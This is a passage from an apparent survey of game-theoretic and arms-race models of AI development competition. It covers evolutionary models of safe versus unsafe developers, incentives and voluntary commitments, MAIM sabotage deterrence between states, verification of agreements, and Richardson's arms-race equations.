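| 20% | 51 | 122 | 62 | 0.6 | unsafe |
| 60% | 51 | 61 | 31 | 0.6 | unsafe |
| 70% | 51 | 46 | 23 | 0.6 | unsafe |
| 90% | 51 | 15 | 8 | 0.6 | safe |

When half the developers in a population are safe and half are unsafe, the strategy that earns more on average is called "risk-dominant". In a large population, this strategy is more likely to replace the other than to be replaced by it. At a risk of 70%, safe developers in this even split would average about 26 and unsafe ones 34, so unsafe conduct spreads. At 90%, unsafe developers would average only 11.

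When the prize is much larger than the market income, mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual unsafe conduct if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safety spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, which divide short races into three zones.

- Above 78%, safety pays best and spreads by itself. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone.
- Between 33% and 78%, the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct spreads although everyone would earn more if all were safe. A rule that enforced safety would help.
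- Below 33%, the innovation zone, unsafe conduct spreads and also pays best, so a safety rule would cost more than it gained.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams, safety spreads only when the risk is above 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. The 33% threshold does not change.

The innovation zone depends heavily on the model's use of payoffs per round. Finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per round, which is reasonable if a developer can go straight into another race. If the race happens only once, total earnings seem a better measure. Two safe developers would then earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones 5,133 each before accounting for the risk of disaster, so mutual safety would be better if that risk were above about 0.7%. Unsafe conduct would still spread at risks up to about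 66%, so nearly all of the innovation zone would join the dilemma zone.

The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so "better" here also means better for the developers. At a 20% risk, unsafe developers earn about 11 points a round more than safe ones. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by the equivalent of more than 53 points a round per developer, a safety rule would be worth having. The argument that regulation can do harm is therefore much stronger for failures that hurt only the responsible firm than for the catastrophes in the contest models.

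### Short and long races

In a long race, the income developers earn along the way matters more than the prize for winning. If the race takes a million steps, a prize of 10,000 adds only about 0.01 per round, so speed matters mainly because it brings a larger share of the market.

Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. This achieves little in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round and, if both are unsafe from then on, keeps that lead and wins the whole prize. In a long race, losing the prize hardly matters, so conditional developers can do well.

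Conditional strategies can spread even when this lowers the group's payoff. Suppose the risk is 40% and nobody inspects the developers. Two unsafe developers average 1.2 each per round, compared with 1.0 for two safe ones, so unsafe conduct would be better for the group. But a conditional developer earns 1.0 against another conditional developer and about 2.0 against an unsafe one, so it averages 1.5 in an evenly mixed population. Conditional strategies therefore spread, and the group ends up with the lower payoff. This happens at risks between 25% and 50%, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in that range.

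That recommendation depends on a questionable assumption. The formula applies the disaster risk only to the developer that was unsafe from the start, so the conditional developer gets its full 2.0, even though both are unsafe in nearly every round. When Han and colleagues let a disaster wipe out the rival's earnings too, conditional strategies spread only above 50%, and the conflict disappears.

Inspection has a much larger effect in long races than in short ones. If an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each round and earns nothing in the rounds when it is, consistently safe developers spread at any level of risk. In a short race the same inspections barely matter, because losing a few rounds of income is trivial compared with the prize.

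### Punishing and rewarding rivals

Speed decides short races, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can change other developers' speed. A punisher slows an unsafe rival but also slows itself somewhat. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to share its work.

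Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 steps a round to slow its unsafe rival by 1 step. The rival's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher now wins. If the punisher has to give up a full step, it stops and loses. But the rival then needs about 198 rounds to finish instead of 67, so its prize per round falls to about a third of what it was.

Punishment can therefore work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If each punisher could halt both its own development and its target's, punishers would be risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone. In most games about cooperation, by contrast, punishment helps only when the punisher loses little by it. But punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe conduct in the innovation zone, where the model's developers would earn more by taking risks.

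Rewards avoid that side effect. A rewarder gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster. If two rewarders each give up 1.5 steps a round to add 3 to the other's speed, they advance at 2.5 steps a round, faster than an unsafe developer. Rewarders are then risk-dominant over unsafe developers at any risk above 44%, compared with a threshold of 78% for ordinary safe developers.

Rewarders never become common, because safe developers that accept help without returning it do better. Unsafe developers can then exploit those safe developers, and the cycle starts again. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe behavior at least as much as rewards do. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions for products known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft or medicines.

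Both policies assume that developers can see who is unsafe and have considerable control over one another's speed, which is a strong assumption about competing AI firms. The 2025 paper *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* examines a more familiar penalty, the loss of reputation. In the paper, press coverage can lead developers to make safe products for users, but not if the reporting is unreliable or if safety or access to the news costs too much.

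### Voluntary commitments

A regulator that punishes all unsafe conduct may also punish it in the innovation zone, because it may not know how risky a technology is until the technology is widely used. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers who break a promise to be safe. Two developers can make this agreement before a race, and it takes effect only if both accept. The model has five strategies.

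| Strategy | If both sides agree | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | safe, and punishes a cheat | unsafe |
| Passive partner | safe, but never punishes | unsafe |
| Cheat | unsafe | unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | never agrees | unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | never agrees | safe |

Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, enforcers when it is moderate, and independent safe developers when it is high. Enforcers have an advantage because they refuse to be safe alone. They race unsafely against an open risk-taker, so neither exploits the other, and their relative success depends on how each does against its own kind. With the earlier numbers and a 60% risk, two enforcers get 51 each, minus the cost of making the agreement, while two risk-takers get 31 each. At a 20% risk, two risk-takers get 62 each, and risk-takers take over. Developers therefore end up with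 whichever conduct gives the group the higher payoff, without a regulator having to estimate the risk.

The results are similar if an outside institution punishes cheats. But if punishment hurts them too little relative to what the punisher loses by imposing it, cheats survive by signing agreements and breaking them. Han and colleagues model agreements only between pairs and leave larger groups to later work, but in AI, two labs that kept a promise to each other could still lose to a third that never made one. Leaving honest risk-takers unpunished makes sense only if they mostly endanger themselves.

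### Unequal developers

In the original model, any developer can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks where they race against and copy only their neighbours. Giving everyone four neighbours on a grid changes little. But in scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common in short races and the dilemma zone shrinks.

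Hubs tend towards safety in short races, probably because their neighbours copy them. An unsafe hub's payoff soon falls as its neighbours become unsafe too, whereas a safe hub's neighbours become profitable to race against. Hubs are influential because each developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide that sum by the number of neighbours, most of the benefit of the network disappears.

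They also make some developers permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. In the dilemma zone, a small number of these "zealots" greatly reduces unsafe conduct. When risk is low, risk-taking declines more gradually. The effect can be excessive in long races, where one permanently safe developer in a thousand, the largest hub, is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when risk-taking would yield a higher payoff.

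These findings might apply to the wider AI industry, where a few large firms compete in many markets and small ones in only one or two. They are less encouraging for the race to AGI, because the leading labs all compete with one another. Their network is much closer to the original model, in which everyone is connected.

### Can a handful of firms evolve?

*The IAEA Solution* criticizes this framework in a footnote for leaving out strategic choice and assuming that a kind of natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. The footnote's alternative assumes that deployment always carries some risk and that failures hurt other players.

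The point about weeding out is a little unfair, since safe developers are the ones that disappear in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt both competitors. The thresholds for short races didn't change, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no payoff left to lose.

A more serious problem is that the developers in the model don't choose strategically. The model has a population of 100 imitators, whereas a few firms with lawyers, forecasts and informants can bargain, bluff and prepare for a rival's next move. Imitation also requires past results to copy, and if the first firm to reach AGI wins a lasting advantage, no firm will have seen an earlier winner gain one. The model seems better suited to ordinary product launches, where firms can see which habits have made money.

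*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses the same round payoffs in a game for paid volunteers. It also compares an evolving population with the Nash equilibria of a game with four strategies. When the maximum risk is 10%, the population mostly settles on unsafe conduct in every round. At 60% it favours starting unsafe and then copying the rival, and at 90% it favours starting safe and then copying the rival. These strategies are also equilibria at the corresponding levels of risk, so players who calculate their best choice from the same four strategies could behave the same way.

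In the original short race, foresight makes no difference below a risk of about 67%, because unsafe conduct is dominant and a calculating firm would choose it too. Above that level, the race is a stag hunt. At a risk of 70%, safe developers do better only if they make up more than 81% of the population, so an evolving population usually becomes unsafe, whereas two firms that trusted each other could both stay safe. The evolutionary model is therefore too pessimistic about firms that can make credible agreements, but only when the risk is already very high.

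Evolutionary models predict shares of a population, not the decisions of a particular lab. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that, with one standard setting, the four-strategy model predicts 98.0% unsafe conduct at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. The paper warns that such figures are not the same kind of quantity as individual choices.

The winner-takes-all prize is a separate assumption. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, points out that several advanced AI systems might coexist, and that shared safety tests or profit-sharing could favour cooperation. If several developers can prosper, the final prize matters less relative to income earned during the race. The race is then more like the long race, where a developer that starts safe and becomes unsafe in response to a rival's unsafe conduct loses little by having started safe.

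## Deterrence, sabotage and verification between states

In most of the models so far, a competitor can race or hold back but can't sabotage a rival's project, as states can. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites three precedents for attacks on AI projects: the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme, the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's, and American hackers targeted North Korea's. Sabotage gives a laggard another way to avoid defeat, so a leader has less reason to expect its lead to last. Sabotage also gives both sides a reason to strike early.

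### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and on whether offensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from defensive ones.

Whether rival states can both feel safe depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If a state needs two dollars of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, each has to outspend the other two to one, which is impossible for both. If fifty cents is enough, both can feel safe with equal budgets. The second condition is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fortresses are clearly defensive, for example, but tanks can be used to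 defend a border or to invade.

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can tell the two apart** | very stable | peaceful states can recognize each other, but aggressors are tempted |
| **Rivals can't tell them apart** | a dilemma, but both can often be safe | most dangerous |

AI may give attackers an advantage. Rendall and colleagues collect warnings that it could help states invent biological weapons, find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, which would favour attack because its owner could strike without fearing retaliation. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. But a government that wrongly fears a disarming first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

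Telling attack from defence looks harder still, because the same data centre can train a model to design medicines or to break into power grids. Governments also can't count AI as they count planes, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could go to war, each expecting to win. Sarah Kreps argues more hopefully in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could bring clarity and strengthen strategic stability. Faster development might shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave less time to correct a mistaken fear.

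### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI system that could dominate everyone else or escape control, and that since every power knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

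MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens sabotage before a project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear bomb. It uses the difference in timing to answer critics who say that an AI attack might be hard to trace or might destroy the victim's ability to hit back. The paper argues that a project that will probably fail is a poor investment, regardless of who sabotages it.

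The argument can be modeled as a game in which two states take turns. Suppose the United States leads and decides whether to race to superintelligence. If it races, China decides whether to sabotage the project. If China does, the United States either backs down or escalates towards war. Higher payoffs are better, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 3 | 3 |
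| It races and China does nothing | 4 | 1 |
| It races, China sabotages, it backs down | 2 | 2 |
| It races, China sabotages, it escalates | 1 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. After an attack, the United States would back down, because that gives it 2 rather than 1. China expects this, so it prefers sabotage (2) to doing nothing (1). The United States therefore expects 2 from racing and 3 from holding back, so it holds back. With these rankings, MAIM does settle into a Nash equilibrium, although *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that it never does.

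The result changes if the United States can commit in advance to escalating. China would then get 0 from sabotage and 1 from doing nothing, so it would do nothing and the United States would race. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest this commitment as an alternative for Washington, along with hardening its data centres and hiding its progress, but they admit that it is risky. As in chicken, if both sides commit, they get the worst outcome.

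In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. But by his own definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, so its probability is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The steps also aren't fully independent because, as Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

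### Seeing the project and drawing the line

A state can attack a rival's AI project only if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two possible intelligence failures. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that put China ahead.

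Even good intelligence can produce many false alarms. Suppose one rival in ten has a secret programme, and spies raise the alarm in 90% of those cases but also in 10% of the innocent ones. Out of a hundred rivals, they would correctly accuse nine and wrongly accuse another nine. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent rival half the time. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes, but a state that expects a sudden breakthrough may not dare to wait.

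Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and that most AI labs have lax security. They're right that their proposal doesn't create the danger. But deterrence still depends on states seeing well enough to attack the right project, and Arnold adds that a spy monitoring a lab looks much like one stealing its secrets.

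States also have to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers, because it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually. Fifteen successive improvements of 5% each more than double a lab's research speed, but no single one may seem to justify a war. A lab could also approach recursion without aiming for it, since a better programming model is likely to be better at AI research too.

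Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the two sides might disagree about whether a lab had automated its research at all. MIRI would rather set the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. That threshold is easier to monitor, but it would also delay useful AI.

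### Would sabotage stop anything?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt leading AI projects. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI development at best. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier version of the model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

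How reliable does sabotage have to be? Suppose dominance is worth *V* to a state, finishing the project costs a further *M*, and sabotage stops the project with probability *h*. Racing pays if

(1 − *h*)*V* > *M*.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state which stops voluntarily loses its programme, and that sabotage would leave it only slightly worse off. One way to express this objection is with the inequality, in which stopping saves the state only *M*. If *V* is 100 and *M* is 10, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter the state.

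The threat becomes stronger if the rival adds a punishment, such as attacks on other industries. A guaranteed punishment worth 40 would lower the required success rate from 90% to 50%. But a state that had just achieved dominance might be impossible to punish. If the rival could impose the punishment only when its sabotage succeeded, the required rate would be 64%. MIRI warns that threats to punish a state tend to be less stable than threats to make its project fail.

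According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. This seems plausible, but it's a weaker claim than saying MAIM would deter the state, because the race would continue.

### Keeping sabotage short of war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ladder of escalation to keep attacks from turning into a war. It runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, and a state would start at the bottom to give its rival a chance to back down. They also propose building data centres far from cities, as Cold War planners did with missile silos, and leaving the centres unhardened against attack. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which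 limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation.

Threats on the lower steps of the escalation ladder are credible but may not stop much, and the more effective threats higher up are harder to believe. A 2018 American policy review said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a follow-up to Rehman and colleagues' critique, says the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left.

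*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to disruption and prepare countermeasures to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In Jervis's terms, this would shift the advantage towards defence. Under MAIM, however, a well-protected AI project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. The two approaches conflict much less over protecting power grids and nuclear forces, since MAIM does not require either side to leave those open to attack.

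### When sabotage pays anyway

A threat deters only if the target can avoid the harm by holding back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which restraint does not protect either country from sabotage. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

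Suppose, for example, that undisturbed growth from AI is worth 3 points to each country. Sabotage lowers the victim's payoff by 2 and raises the attacker's by 1, because the attacker cares about relative power. Each country gets 3 if neither attacks and 2 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Attacking adds one point whatever the other country does, so sabotage is the dominant strategy.

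MAIM requires different payoffs, in which attacking a rival that is holding back does the attacker more harm than good, perhaps because of the risk of war, but attacking a rival that is close to dominance is worth that risk. If sabotage is worthwhile in both cases, holding back does not protect a state. MIRI reports that in two sets of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret while continuing their own. This outcome is closer to Root's equilibrium than to deterrence.

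Root then adds three complications: repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each makes competition more intense. Repetition probably doesn't help because, as in the earlier repeated games, one side could gain a decisive weapon before any punishment began.

Root's model allows cooperation only when it includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. These dangers play the same role as *x* in the two-player games. Root concludes that they could support cooperation on nonproliferation.

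### Verification and the temptation to cheat

Verification lets one state check whether another is keeping an agreement. That knowledge can be enough for states to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if cheating also brings a penalty.

Suppose a secret project takes *T* months. The other side has a probability *d* of discovering it in any month and then needs *r* months to stop it. To escape, the project has to stay hidden for the first *T* − *r* months. If success is worth *G* and getting caught costs *L*, cheating doesn't pay when

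(1 − *d*)^(*T* − *r*) < *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 25, the chance of escape has to be below 20%.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Escape if hidden for 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

With a 10% chance of discovery each month, a two-year project has about an 8% chance of escaping discovery and isn't worth the risk if the response is immediate. If the response takes a year, the project has to stay hidden for only the first twelve months, and cheating is worth the risk. If the only penalty is a protest worth 5, the chance of escape has to be below 5% to deter cheating, so even an immediate response wouldn't deter the two-year project.

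In the 1980s, the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze described a similar standard, under which verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to deny the violator any benefit. Inspectors can miss smaller violations and still meet this standard.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with ordinary espionage and develop into shared inspections, since rivals would prefer those to an all-out race. That could happen if spies can initially see enough to make the first threats credible. Delaney thinks whether mutual restraint lasted would also depend on verification, because a state that couldn't check on its rival would be under pressure to abandon the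 restraint first.

### What can inspectors count?

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to see. A hundred thousand chips that draw a kilowatt each need 100 megawatts even before cooling, and that much power and heat is difficult to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Such checks would be easiest while frontier AI needs large, concentrated clusters, and harder if developers could spread the work across many small sites.

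Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for or how efficiently. Developers can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model. Arnold points to better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which developers can conceal more easily than a building. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, surprised American officials by achieving strong results at much lower cost than leading American models. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after three years a limit of 100,000 chips would allow results that once required 800,000, so an agreement that limited only the number of chips would have to keep lowering the limit.

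The first strategic arms agreements of the Cold War, in 1972, limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines, and the superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They did not accept extensive inspections on their own territory until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it. Data centres, like silos, are easier to monitor from outside than algorithms, which are closer to the work of a biological laboratory.

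Arms control also succeeded in conditions that may not hold for AI. Two countries that could already destroy each other gained little from a few hidden missiles. *The IAEA Solution* contrasts this with the race to build a first bomb, in which almost succeeding is worth very little and a single breakthrough is decisive. If superintelligence is like the first bomb, *G* is enormous, and an agreement works only if the chance of cheating undetected is tiny.

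### Trading technology for restraint

A laggard can be kept from racing by threats or by making it worthwhile to stay out. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models the second approach. Two states build up knowledge of basic AI. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that hurts both. Any discovery might be the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

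Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the race resumes permanently. The leader is guaranteed to win, the laggard gets free technology, and both suffer fewer failures.

This deal can fail when the leader is either too far ahead or not far enough ahead, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, it poses so little threat that the leader would rather keep its knowledge.

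Lowering the stakes can also break the pact. In the same example, cutting the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the laggard willing to give up at any distance behind the leader, but the leader then has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. This contradicts the usual advice to make the prize smaller, but only for agreements in which the leader has to share with a competitor to keep it from racing.

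A leader that pays a laggard money to stay out of the race will keep extending its lead, and eventually it will have no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal from the start. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

A pact between a leader and a laggard doesn't always need perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret. The pact can still hold if transformative AI is far off or failures are damaging, because the small chance of victory wouldn't justify a secret programme. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them on a fixed schedule. That pact can collapse by accident if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

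The pact prevents a race but doesn't slow the leader, who keeps working towards transformative AI. In the model, reaching it carries no special risk of catastrophe. If the main danger is that the leader's own system escapes control, an agreement that guarantees the leader's victory isn't enough.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet draft lacked this bargain, which the superpowers added after other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

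The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason nuclear weapons haven't spread further, since many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Some studies have found that civilian nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to seek a bomb, although one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Five countries had already tested nuclear weapons before the treaty, so it didn't have to settle who would get them first.

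## Arms-race equations and system dynamics simulations

Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known pair describes two rivals that only react to what they see, unlike the states in the deterrence models, which work out how a rival will respond before they act. Later modellers built computer simulations on Richardson's idea, including one of competition in autonomous weapons.

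### Richardson's equations

If *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of two rivals, A and B, their arms change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side builds in response to the other's arms. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, called them "defence coefficients". The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly fatigue and expense slow each side's buildup, an effect that grows with the side's own arms. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are grievances, which lead a side to arm even if its rival has no arms. A side's grievance term is negative if that side is content.

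For AI, *x* and *y* could be the computing capacity of two firms or states. Much AI investment would then belong in *g*, because firms would build data centres to serve customers even without a rival. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

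Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

To see whether the rivals would settle there, suppose A adds one unit of arms. B eventually adds *l*/*b* units in response, and A then adds another *kl*/*ab* units. Each round of responses multiplies the increase by *kl*/*ab*. If *ab* is larger than *kl*, the increases shrink and arms levels stabilize. If *kl* is larger, each increase exceeds the last and arms levels grow without limit.

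The full solution gives the same condition. The distances from the balance point grow or shrink at two rates, *r*, which solve

*r*² + (*a* + *b*)*r* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

The two rates add up to −(*a* + *b*) and multiply to *ab* − *kl*. When *ab* exceeds *kl*, both rates are negative, so any disturbance dies away. When *kl* exceeds *ab*, one rate is positive, and arms levels grow exponentially.

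If two identical rivals start with no arms, and *a* and *g* are both 1, their arms stay equal. Each side's arms then grow at a rate of (*k* − 1)*x* + 1 and can settle only at 1/(1 − *k*).

| *k* | Arms after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 63.9 | never settles |

After two years the three races look much alike, so an observer would have trouble telling which would grow without limit. Halving the grievance *g* halves the final level when *k* is 0.9, but only slows the growth when *k* is 1.1.

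Two contented rivals can still race if they start with enough arms. If *g* is −1 and *k* is 1.1, arms that start below 10 on each side shrink to zero, while arms that start above 10 grow without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people blame as aggressive intent is really defensiveness, which the model represents with *k* and *l* rather than *g* and *h*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies equations of this kind to a race in AI capability between attackers and defenders, and also finds a line dividing containment from runaway growth.

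Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That race always settles, because a side's own arms now discourage further building both by adding expense and by narrowing the gap. He thought this version inadequate, since arms races do occur. But the race settles only because each side aims for parity. If each wants a 10% lead, like the rivals with 100 and 110 weapons in the earlier example, and expense doesn't hold them back, each trip around the loop multiplies any increase by 1.21.

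More rivals make a runaway race more likely. Suppose *a* is 1 and each side reacts to every other with a strength of 0.6. Two sides would settle, but three would not, because each would react to two others with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds *a*. This matters for AI because several firms are watching one another.

### How the equations fared against spending data

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed the two alliances had the same coefficients and added the equations. The yearly rise in total spending, plotted against the total, should then lie on a straight line with a slope of *k* − *a*.

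The fit was very close. The slope was about 0.73 a year, and the line reached zero growth at a total of about £195 million. A positive slope means that *k* is larger than *a*, so the race should escalate without limit.

| Year | Total defence budgets (£ million) | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
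| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

Richardson measured goodwill between the alliances by their trade, and took £195 million as the amount of defence spending that this goodwill could offset. Defence spending above that amount slightly more than doubled every year.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because five budgets give only four yearly changes, and a line with two free constants can fit four points fairly easily. Adding the alliances' budgets together also hides whether the alliances were reacting to each other. If each had raised spending for its own reasons, such as pressure from its arms makers, the total could have followed the same line. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this an identification problem and adds that both sides might also be responding to a third country.

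Later researchers estimated each side's equation separately, usually without success. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' military spending was linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's model implies. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, had earlier used a repeated two-by-two game instead, in which each country chooses high or low spending. Richardson's model fitted India and Pakistan better. Smith reports more evidence of a steady reaction between their military budgets from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

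A failed test doesn't clearly refute the model either. The researcher has to choose a measure, such as budgets, shares of national income or warhead counts, and a time lag, and either choice could be at fault. Smith points out that the same freedom lets researchers keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed. AI would pose the same problem, since spending, chips and test scores could each lead to a different conclusion about who was reacting to whom.

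### Escalation and delay

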